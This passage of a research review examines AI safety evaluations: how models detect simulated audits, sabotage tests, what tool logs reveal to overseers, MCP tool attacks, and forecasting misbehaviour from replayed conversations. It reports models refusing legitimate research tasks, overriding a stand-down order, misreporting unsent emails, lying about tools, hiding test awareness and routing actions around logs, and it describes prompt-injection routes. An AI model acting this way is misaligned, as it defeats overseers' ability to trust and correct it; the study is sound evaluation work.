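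The team found no sabotage by these models or by GPT-5. A judge model flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. This is encouraging evidence, but UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 also often refused the research tasks, which left them no chance to sabotage those tasks covertly. Similarly, the GPT models in *SayDo* never reached the spill they were meant to deal with.

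The refusals also occurred in real use. While the team was preparing the study, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format descriptions of the scenarios. In another project, it declined to write code that would edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment, until a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest the refusals were not just a reaction to the tests.

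Kissane and colleagues gave the Petri auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. They tried this in five scenarios that, like *ImpossibleBench*, gave coding agents a test that no honest fix could pass. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often as before. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary because a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

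The library helped much less with a shutdown scenario, where the win rate stayed near zero. Most of the clues that it was a test were in the task itself. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

### Repeated critique and a real coding harness

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested two further methods on newer models. Critique refinement improves each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it:

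1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target model reads the transcript and the draft, and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft accordingly.
4. Another copy of the target chooses the more realistic of the two versions, which then goes through a second round of critique.
5. Four such chains run in parallel, and their winners compete in a knockout to decide which action the target sees.

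The team ran 149 scenarios with each of four models and used the target model to judge realism, so the target model's judgments guide the improvements.

The other method, DISH, runs the target model inside a real coding harness. Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Gemini in Gemini CLI. The auditor still controls what the target sees by intercepting messages between the harness and the model, but the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are the ones used in deployment. The team tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each.

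| Target | Critique: realism win rate before and after | Real harness: realism win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not in this comparison | 1% → 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Both methods helped, but even the improved audits rarely fooled Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. With the harness, the gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the real harness with a lighter critique gave the highest win rate for every model, though only 9% for GPT-5.5. By contrast, in a variant of the experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 chose unimproved Petri audits over real transcripts in 66% of pairs. More capable models seem much better at detecting simulations.

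Critique made models less likely to say they suspected a test, while the harness alone had little effect. But a model that stops mentioning a test can still recognise one, so a developer who measured only stated suspicion would think the problem was almost solved when it wasn't. In a variant with eleven rounds of critique, Opus 4.7's average score for stated suspicion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 to below 0.01, yet it could still identify the audit in 89% of pairs.

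Using the target model as critic and judge could also produce audits that match its preferences without being more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Both methods still improved realism. They also compared critique with longer audits that used a similar amount of computing, with 235 turns instead of 30, split across several attempts. The most realistic attempt for Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique on the same comparisons. But the longer audits uncovered more bad behaviour, so they suit testers who want to find as much of it as possible and aren't worried about models behaving well only for the test.

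To keep the task itself from revealing the test, the team also had the auditor re-create 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions, starting from the user's real first message. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still identified the simulation more than 80% of the time. The older models in AISI's study were close to chance on ordinary tasks. The two studies used different harnesses and constructed their pairs differently, but a simulated environment that was realistic enough for 2025 models may not be realistic enough for newer ones.

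### Why misbehaviour rose in three models and fell in GPT-5.5

If models had been behaving well because they recognised the tests, more realistic tests should have revealed more misbehaviour. With critique, the average score for "concerning" behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. To find out why, Ahlqvist and colleagues read the transcripts of the Claude models and GPT-5.5, leaving out Gemini because its score had changed the least.

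The critique made the audits longer and more gradual for every target, with less open malice and less pressure to act. The share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8. These audits gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, and the models had different weaknesses.

GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary audits was taking drastic action nobody had requested. In one scenario, it monitored emissions at a power station and could alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it found that managers had hidden excess emissions, and a director ordered it to stand down. When it then learned that a falsified report would be submitted in an hour, it overrode the order and sent a second alert. In the more realistic version, the plant had not broken any limit and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the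 approved channel and left the decision to management. The number of its audits that scored high for unrequested initiative fell from 13 to 5.

Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable to harmful requests that looked like routine work. As the shopping assistant of a hidden online market, it refused nine times when a user bluntly asked for illegal drugs. When the instructions resembled those of an ordinary shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer, it searched the listings and ranked the sellers, and objected only a turn later. The number of audits in which it scored high for going along with such requests, or with a user's mistaken views, rose from 4 to 19. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused even the disguised drug request.

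Opus 4.8 also misreported its work more often in the longer audits. In one, it told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The number of its audits with high scores for this kind of problem rose from 5 to 14. The ordinary audits had been too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

The rise in the Claude models' scores is therefore weak evidence that they had been hiding bad behaviour. The realistic audits included more situations in which these models do badly and fewer in which GPT-5.5 does badly. The scoring rules may also have contributed to the rise. They cap the score at 4 out of 10 for anything a target does after saying that its actions aren't real, so a model that stops saying this can score worse without acting differently. However, the cap can't explain the new kinds of behaviour in the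 transcripts.

GPT-5.5's improvement is just as hard to interpret. Its critiques often led the auditor away from the original purpose of the test, and a few of its audits consisted of routine work until the turns ran out. This drift doesn't explain the improvement, which was almost as large in audits that stayed on their subject. But many of those audits no longer included the emergency that had provoked the drastic action, so GPT-5.5 might still act drastically in a real emergency.

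A single score for "concerning" behaviour also combines misalignment with misuse and mistakes. Some of the added misbehaviour was misuse, such as helping a customer buy drugs. Some was either misalignment or a mistake, such as telling a director about an email that was never sent.

### Near-zero sabotage in Gram and more harm in ANCHOR

Two other results from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Gram, a framework similar to Petri, tests Gemini agents for sabotage. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, its developers, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, found that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. But *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) found that realistic surroundings made an agent's work more dangerous.

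In *ANCHOR*, one model plays a persistent malicious user who wants an agent's help with crimes taken from US court cases. Song and Qi gave Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, 30 such tasks in a plain setting. They then repeated the tasks with added project instructions, everyday workplace files and simulated company applications, which the agent reached through MCP. Judge models scored the results from 0 to 100:

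| Score | Plain setting | Realistic files and applications |
|---|---|---|
| Help towards the crime | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Scale of harm the work could enable | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Harm and risk (average of the two above) | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Action beyond what the user asked for | 29.6 | 55.2 |

The headline figure rose from 82.1 to 85.9, but it combines two opposite changes. The agent helped somewhat less with the crime itself, but its output could do harm on a larger scale. Unrequested action nearly doubled. Song and Qi suggest that the agent built more complete systems because it had a realistic workplace.

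This doesn't show that the agent behaved worse because it believed the situation was real. Song and Qi didn't measure whether it found the new setting more convincing, and the added databases and communication systems gave it more resources to use. The new setting also couldn't have reduced refusals, since the agent ended up complying with every task in both conditions.

The two results are compatible because Gram and *ANCHOR* changed and measured different things. Gram looked for sabotage that agents commit on their own initiative, and its testers reduced the encouragement to misbehave. In *ANCHOR*, a criminal kept pressing the agent in both conditions, and the scores measured how much harm the agent could do by complying. A realistic environment could easily make an agent more useful to a criminal without giving it a motive for sabotage. The two studies also tested different models.

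Gram's result also does not show that realism reduces sabotage, because the nudges changed as well. The nudges may well have mattered more, since the Gemini models in Krakovna and colleagues' honeypot tests schemed only when the prompt pushed them towards it. Still, if the Gemini agents had been behaving well only because they recognised crude tests, sabotage should have risen as the tests became more realistic. It fell to almost nothing, which counts against that explanation unless the agents also recognised the improved tests. Some of the earlier sabotage may have come from models that treated an implausible scenario as fiction and played along.

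An experiment could separate these effects by testing plain and realistic surroundings, each with and without nudges. All four versions would need the same opportunity for sabotage, and the testers would have to check whether the model recognised each one as a test. If only the nudges mattered, sabotage would fall equally in both surroundings.

### Evaluation awareness in the newest models

Tests do not seem to be getting harder for models to recognise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to passages from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

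Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's predecessor, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable across settings, and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The update also treats "verbalized metagaming" separately, meaning reasoning by a model about things like how it will be graded or rewarded. A model could do this without wondering whether the task is real, so more realistic tests wouldn't necessarily stop it.

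### Can shared harnesses make tests more faithful?

Agent-friendly interfaces may help avoid some of these problems. If a deployed agent already works through a standard harness and protocol, testers can use the same ones instead of making up a tool to imitate a website that people use. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the documentation for the released version of DISH, makes this argument for coding agents. The target sees exactly the system prompt, tool definitions and message format it would see in production, so the auditor has less to invent and the test has fewer ways to differ from real use.

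This also saves work. Souly and colleagues had to reconstruct Claude Code's tools from its network traffic, whereas DISH runs the program itself. Testers can also load a real code repository into the sandbox, so a command to read a file returns an actual file. MCP could extend the idea beyond coding. The shop's testers could replace its live order server with a copy whose `cancel_order` tool has the same description and schema, so the agent's tool list would look identical. *ANCHOR* already connects the agent to simulated company applications through MCP.

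The argument is sound for fidelity, because a test in the harness that a company deploys can reveal faults that a test in a different harness would miss. It is much weaker for realism, since the real harness raised Opus 4.8's win rate by only one percentage point. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared DISH audits with ordinary Petri audits, models chose the DISH version as more realistic in 62% to 82% of pairs, but looking more realistic than Petri is a much lower standard than passing for real use.

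One reason is that an auditor using DISH can still invent the user and the tool results, because a standard interface doesn't supply them. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain disappeared when the judge could no longer see the text that the harness had added, so the rest of the audit was no more convincing than before. Kissane and colleagues found that their library of real materials made inconsistent tool results slightly more common, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

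Companies also customise their agents, so two that both use Claude Code and MCP may still differ in their instructions, permissions, stored passwords and years of untidy customer records. A test that copies only the harness leaves these differences out. If testers mostly used default settings and companies rarely did, the defaults might become a clue that the model is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested each model only in its own developer's harness, so their results don't show whether the gains depend on the model's familiarity with it.

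Even in a perfect copy of the company's systems, a model can still recognize a test from the task. Researchers have begun to reduce this problem by building tests from production conversations, but those conversations won't include dangerous situations that have not yet happened, so testers still have to invent tasks for them. They can at least run these tasks in the harness the company uses and report how often the model could tell it was being tested.

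## What records of tool calls show overseers and what they miss

An overseer, whether a person or a monitoring program, usually learns what an agent did from a record of its actions. How clearly that record shows an action depends on the interface the agent used. A deletion can be obvious in a typed tool's log and almost unreadable in a browser's, even if the harness recorded every step in both.

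### One deletion, three records

Suppose the shop's support agent deletes the account of customer 2208, and the harness logs every action with its result.

When an agent uses a typed tool, the log shows a call such as `{"name":"delete_customer","arguments":{"customer_id":"2208"}}`, followed by the server's confirmation. An overseer can identify the action from these two entries alone.

When an agent uses a shell, the log records the text of each command. Anyone who reads SQL, the standard language for database queries, can understand `psql shop -c "DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 2208"`. But the agent could also put the same instruction in a script and run it with `python3 tidy.py`. The log then shows only that the script ran, and the overseer has to find out what the file contained at that moment.

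A browser agent's log might show `click(612, 348)` and then `click(655, 410)`. Only the screenshots show that the first click was on a delete button and the second on a confirmation. Automated overseers need this context too. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether web agents follow rules in business software. To judge a click, its programs check details such as the type of action, the page element clicked, the page's address and sometimes the page's code.

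| | Typed tool | Shell | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | The action and the customer number | A command, which may only start a script | Positions or elements on a page |
| What else the overseer needs | Nothing, to identify the action | The contents of any script | The page as it looked at each step |
| How to find every deletion | Search for the tool's name | Search for many possible commands and scripts | Interpret each page |
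| Where a check can stop the deletion | In the server, before the tool runs | In the database's permissions | In the website's permissions or confirmation page |

None of the three records shows whether the agent made the deletion because the customer asked for it or to get rid of an open complaint. The overseer needs the conversation to determine this, along with the agent's written reasoning if the harness keeps it.

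The typed record can also omit side effects. If the database deletes a customer's orders along with the account, the server's reply includes this only if the developer programmed it to. The browser record could be better here, because a screenshot might show the website's warning that 14 orders will also be deleted.

### The case for structured records

Structure helps most when typed tools are the agent's only way to act, because every attempt then has to go through a server that can refuse it. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, requires servers to validate all inputs and control access. It also lets them limit the list of tools to those the caller has permission to use. Checking actions beforehand matters more for agents than for chatbots because, as Li and colleagues point out, a filter can catch a harmful sentence but can't undo a deletion.

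The July 2026 version of MCP added more places for such checks. Requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company can block `delete_customer` at a gateway, a program that all its agents' requests pass through, without reading the rest of each message. A tool can also reply with a question for the user instead of a result, and the harness then repeats the call with the user's answer. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomes this as a way to confirm a query that would delete data.

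Typed tools also make misbehaviour easier to count. The list of tools gives an evaluator a good idea of what the agent could have done, the calls show what it tried, and the refusals show what the server stopped. Because the check recorded each blocked email, Voroshilov could tell that the email agent was still trying to contact ineligible people. With a shell, an evaluator would have to work out the agent's opportunities from its files, passwords and network access.

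This is a strong argument, but it is inferred from the design. Neither the specification nor the announcement reports whether overseers catch more misbehaviour with typed tools.

### Where the structure runs out

A typed tool can have an argument that accepts any text. One of the specification's examples is `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query. An agent could read one order or empty the customer table under the same tool name. In the example, the harness copies the region into a header but not the query, so a gateway that reads only headers could log where the query ran but not that it deleted anything. A tool that runs shell commands has the same weakness, and wrapping the shell in MCP doesn't make its commands easier to understand.

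A single call may also make little sense without the calls before it. MCP no longer has sessions linking a series of requests, so a server that needs to keep information between calls gives the agent an identifier to pass back. For example, a log entry might show an agent adding an item to basket `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the overseer would have to look up whose basket that is. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a way to attach a shared tracking number to related requests. It also deprecates the protocol's logging feature and recommends general-purpose monitoring tools instead. A company that adopts MCP therefore doesn't automatically get a complete log of what its agents do.

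The largest gap is activity that never goes through the logged tools. Suppose an agent makes 10 forbidden deletions a month, all with the logged, typed tool. The operator tightens the tool's permissions, and the agent then makes 2 deletions a month with the tool and 6 through a shell that nobody logs. Logged deletions have fallen by 80%, but total deletions have fallen by only 20%. The share of deletions that the log records has dropped from 100% to 25%.

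### How far to trust a tool's label

MCP lets servers label their tools with annotations, so that a harness can treat a search differently from a deletion. Apart from a display name, there are four, and each is a yes-or-no hint. A post about them by Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the assumption that applies when a label is missing, and an example of how a harness might use each one:

| Annotation | What it indicates | If missing, assume | Possible use |
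|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | Yes | Treat its results as possibly hostile |

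An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. Many servers leave out the labels, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply this cautious assumption.

MCP doesn't enforce the accuracy of a tool's annotations. A malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and have it delete files, so the specification requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first proposed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a harness could use them if they were untrusted. The compromise was to call them all hints and let each harness determine how much weight to give them.

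Labels are most useful when a company runs its own servers, because the company can check that the labels are accurate and base rules on them. On a server run by someone else, labels are only unverified information. Most harnesses don't make this distinction and treat any server the user installs as trusted. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

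Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time, but the danger may come from combining tools. The post cites software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that can search a user's email, read web pages and post messages has all three. A hidden instruction on a web page could then make it post the contents of a private email, even though each tool works as labeled. To catch this, a monitor has to track what the agent has read throughout the session.

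### Tools that don't do what the log suggests

A log of tool calls is only as reliable as the servers and harness that produce it. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one of them is compromised. Each of its 245 tests adds one attack to an ordinary task for agents that use real MCP servers, such as financial analysis or managing code. The tests cover 20 kinds of attack, which come from the server in about three-quarters of the tests and from the harness or the user's input in the rest.

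Attacks succeeded in 29.8% of tests for the most resistant of 13 models, Qwen3-235B, and in 48.2% for the least resistant, o4-mini. A general safety warning in the prompt lowered the average success rate from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The models completed between 9% and 21% of the tasks under attack, and attacks tended to succeed more often against those that completed more. Some of the resistance may therefore be security by incompetence again, with models resisting attacks because they were less capable.

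In one test, the user asked about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a tampered tool description changed the stock symbol to Tesla's. The agent planned the task correctly and then looked up the wrong company. An overseer might catch this by comparing the user's request with the call's arguments. Other attacks are harder to spot in a log. A server can change what a tool does in a later version, so two log entries with the same tool name and arguments can record different actions. An attacker who controls the harness can alter the results before the agent or anyone else reads them.

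These tests measure hijacking, not misaligned behaviour, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark shows that attackers can exploit MCP tools, but it has no version of the tasks without MCP, so it doesn't show whether those tools are riskier than a browser or a shell.

### What passes between agents

Many companies divide work among several agents, which creates records that an overseer may never read. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information such agents share. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gives an agent a task in healthcare, finance, law or corporate work, along with confidential facts. The agent typically receives 29 such facts but needs only 3 for the task. An agent booking an appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

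Five models attempted each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as two agents, with a coordinator delegating work to the other. That produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. Any unnecessary fact counted as a leak, whether it appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

| Where private information leaked | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
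| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Anywhere, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the agents leaked something internally but the final answer was clean. An overseer who read only the final answers would miss these leaks and think that using two agents had reduced leakage. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as missing 41.7% of violations, which understates the problem. Only 68.9% of runs contained a leak, so an audit of final answers would pass about 61% of the runs that did (41.7 / 68.9).

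How serious this is depends on what counts as a leak. In most of these cases, no outsider saw the information. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat needless sharing inside a system as a violation because privacy laws limit it and because the data might later escape through a log or a compromised agent, but they don't claim that every instance breaches confidentiality. Half of the scenarios included an attack, yet messages between agents leaked about as often without one (69.3%) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). Most of the leaks therefore look like careless oversharing, which is closer to a mistake than to misaligned behaviour.

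The models are also old, and their leak rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of its internal conversations and Mistral Large in 96.2%. Leaks may be less common with newer models and more common in systems with more than two agents. Overseers still face the risk that agents can behave differently in unaudited channels than in the audited one.

A separate experiment on a smaller set of scenarios without attacks shows how a safeguard can make this worse. A filter on the final answer cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. To a company that audits only final answers, the filter would appear to have solved the problem. In another small experiment, a prototype that filtered messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Such a filter is possible only if the harness can read what the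 agents send each other.

An overseer who searches messages only for exact values can miss private information that the agent has paraphrased. For example, an agent might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of copying the diagnostic code. On a labelled set of 1,000 excerpts, searches for planted markers and standard formats, such as credit card numbers, found 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93%. Searching a log therefore works well for finding every call to `delete_customer`, but much less well for finding private information in a free-text argument.

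Fuller records also create a privacy risk. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. System logs contained such data even more often, because they included the agents' reasoning. A company that logs everything to protect its customers creates another store of their private data and has to control who can read it.

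### Counting success only when the agent kept the rules

A good record makes it possible to score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Levy and colleagues propose a measure called completion under policy, or CuP:

CuP = tasks completed without breaking any rule / all tasks

ST-WebAgentBench attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks in a code-hosting service, an online shop's admin site and customer-management software. The rules include asking the user before deleting a record, avoiding certain pages and not inventing missing details. Three web agents based on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. About 38% of the apparent successes involved at least one violation, which an ordinary benchmark would not have shown.

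Unlike a test that counts only violations, CuP gives a do-nothing agent a score of zero.

Combining ability and compliance in one number hides other differences, though. An agent that deletes the wrong record and then fails its task scores zero, as does one that gets stuck on the first page. Levy and colleagues therefore also report a risk ratio, the number of violations of each kind divided by the number of rules of that kind. The agent with the highest CuP, at 20%, still broke the rules on asking for consent 37 times.

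A small gap between completion and CuP can also mislead. The agent WebVoyager completed 12.8% of tasks and had a CuP of 10.3%, so it broke no rules in most of the tasks it completed. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent seldom reaching the pages where the rules applied, which gave it fewer opportunities to break them.

CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although plain completion hardly changed. Some of that drop is expected because more rules give an agent more chances to break one. An agent that kept each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all five rules in only 59% of runs. The drop therefore doesn't prove that agents follow each rule less reliably when there are more of them, but it still matters to companies, whose agents may have to follow dozens of rules at once.

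The interface also affects how hard the rules are to check. In Levy and colleagues' tests, checking rules about forbidden areas, security and error handling required custom code for each task, because those rules depended on particular page states. With typed tools, a program could check the order of two calls to test whether the agent asked the user before deleting a record. The program would still need to check the question's wording, since an agent that asked "Shall I continue?" has not told the user that it is about to delete anything.

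### What a person's approval is worth

Many harnesses ask the user to approve risky actions. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that harnesses show the user the arguments before sending them. Structured tool calls help users make an informed decision, because a request to delete customer 2208 is easier to judge than a request to click at a pair of coordinates.

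Approval prompts often leave out useful information. According to Model Context Protocol, no MCP harness showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts as of March 2026, even though the most common use of annotations was deciding when to show a prompt. People differ in how much interruption they will accept. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while large companies want more detailed annotations. GitHub offers a read-only mode that prevents changes, so there are none to approve, and about 17% of its users turn it on.

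The share of requests that people approve says little about how well they oversee an agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 10 approves 99.0% of requests. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100%. The approval rates are almost the same, but the careful reviewer stops all the harm and the other stops none. A high rate could equally mean that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. The useful figure is

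refusal rate for harmful requests = harmful requests refused / harmful requests shown

To calculate it, someone has to establish independently which requests were harmful. A company could do this by reviewing a sample afterwards, or by mixing in test requests that a careful person should refuse and that do nothing if approved.

ST-WebAgentBench measures whether an agent asks for permission, but its simulated user approves every request automatically, so it can't show how often a real person would notice and refuse a bad one. A refusal rate from real users would still cover only the requests they see. If a harness skips confirmation for tools labelled read-only, and one of those tools can delete records, users are never asked to approve its deletions.

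## Comparisons of test results with real use

The most direct way to check whether a test result transfers is to compare it with what happens in real use. Caban uses the term "predictive criterion validity" for the extent to which a score predicts performance in real deployment. Li and colleagues' survey showed that few safety tests have been checked this way. The most thorough attempt so far comes from OpenAI, which can compare its forecasts with records of how its models behaved after release.

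### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often a new model will misbehave by giving it conversations that people had with its predecessor:

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
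2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model grades the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a customer once asked GPT-5.2 to check whether a shop had a jacket in stock. The replay gives GPT-5.4 the same conversation up to that question, and the grader checks whether GPT-5.4 invents a search result.

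Tests built from real use, unlike invented ones, don't require anyone to guess how common opportunities to misbehave are. Using the same grader before and after release also makes the two rates comparable, but the comparison won't reveal what the grader misses both times. If it misses half of all lies before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

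The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven concern harmful content (such as hate or help with violent crime), eight concern misaligned behaviour (such as lying about tools), and one records whether the model mentions being evaluated. The team fixed its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release, because it had improved the method in the meantime, but before looking at the post-release data. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

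### How the forecasts compared with real rates

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from very accurate to badly wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
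| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Replay correctly predicted whether a problem would get better or worse 84% of the time among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with an existing OpenAI test that reuses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Where both methods applied, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in 7. For example, the existing test recorded no extremist content from either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. Its results also suggested that GPT-5.1 would help with violent crime more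 often than GPT-5, but the real rate fell by almost half.

However, the existing test covers only harmful content, much of which is misuse. The comparison therefore doesn't show that replay beats conventional tests of misaligned behaviour.

The assumption that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's was harder to beat. Replay came closer to the new model's actual rates in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change that much, so can't use replay only where it works best. Still, replay can predict that a new model will be worse, which assuming no change can't do, and it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

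The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Recalculating the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone from the published rates gives about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that nothing changes.

### Why some forecasts missed

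A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay software differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This kept the users' requests the same, so any systematic difference from GPT-5.4's real behaviour had to come from the replay software.

Faults in the software caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main fault, since fixed, was generating replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses. Although OpenAI was testing its own model on its own users' requests, a difference in the surrounding software still made a forecast badly wrong. Outside testers who imitate a company's systems could easily make larger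 errors without finding out.

Changes in what users ask mattered less in this study but still had some effect. Rates often varied within the lifetime of a single model, and the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The team suggests using only the most recent conversations in future.

### How rare behaviours fared

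Five of the 20 categories occurred fewer than 10 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real use. Forecasts for four of them were within a factor of 1.7 of the actual rates. The fifth, extremist content, was about 3.5 times as common as forecast, although replay correctly predicted the increase. So moderately rare behaviour is not necessarily harder to forecast than common behaviour.

Replays can miss much rarer behaviour. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations could expect dozens of such failures after a test that found none.

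The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The team showed afterwards that the audit would have detected calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. That sample could rule out only new behaviours that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, assuming the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. The calculator hacking result is weak evidence for that assumption, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

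One remedy is to replay more of the conversations in which serious misbehaviour is likely, then correct the estimate for this oversampling. The study proposes this but doesn't test it.

### Whether the model noticed the replay

A replayed conversation contains a real person's request, so it should give a model few clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

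| Share of cases in which GPT-5.2... | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| classified the conversation as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was at most 2.6 times the rate in real use. GPT-5.2, when asked, would therefore have identified at most about 14% of them as tests. Simulated audits did much worse, with low realism win rates.

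In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, whereas a new model continues a predecessor's and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being evaluated in 2.7 of 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use. But it could have noticed the evaluation without mentioning it, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra show more signs of evaluation awareness.

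### Replaying the work of agents

Most of this evidence comes from chat. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also generated only one reply per conversation, though early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

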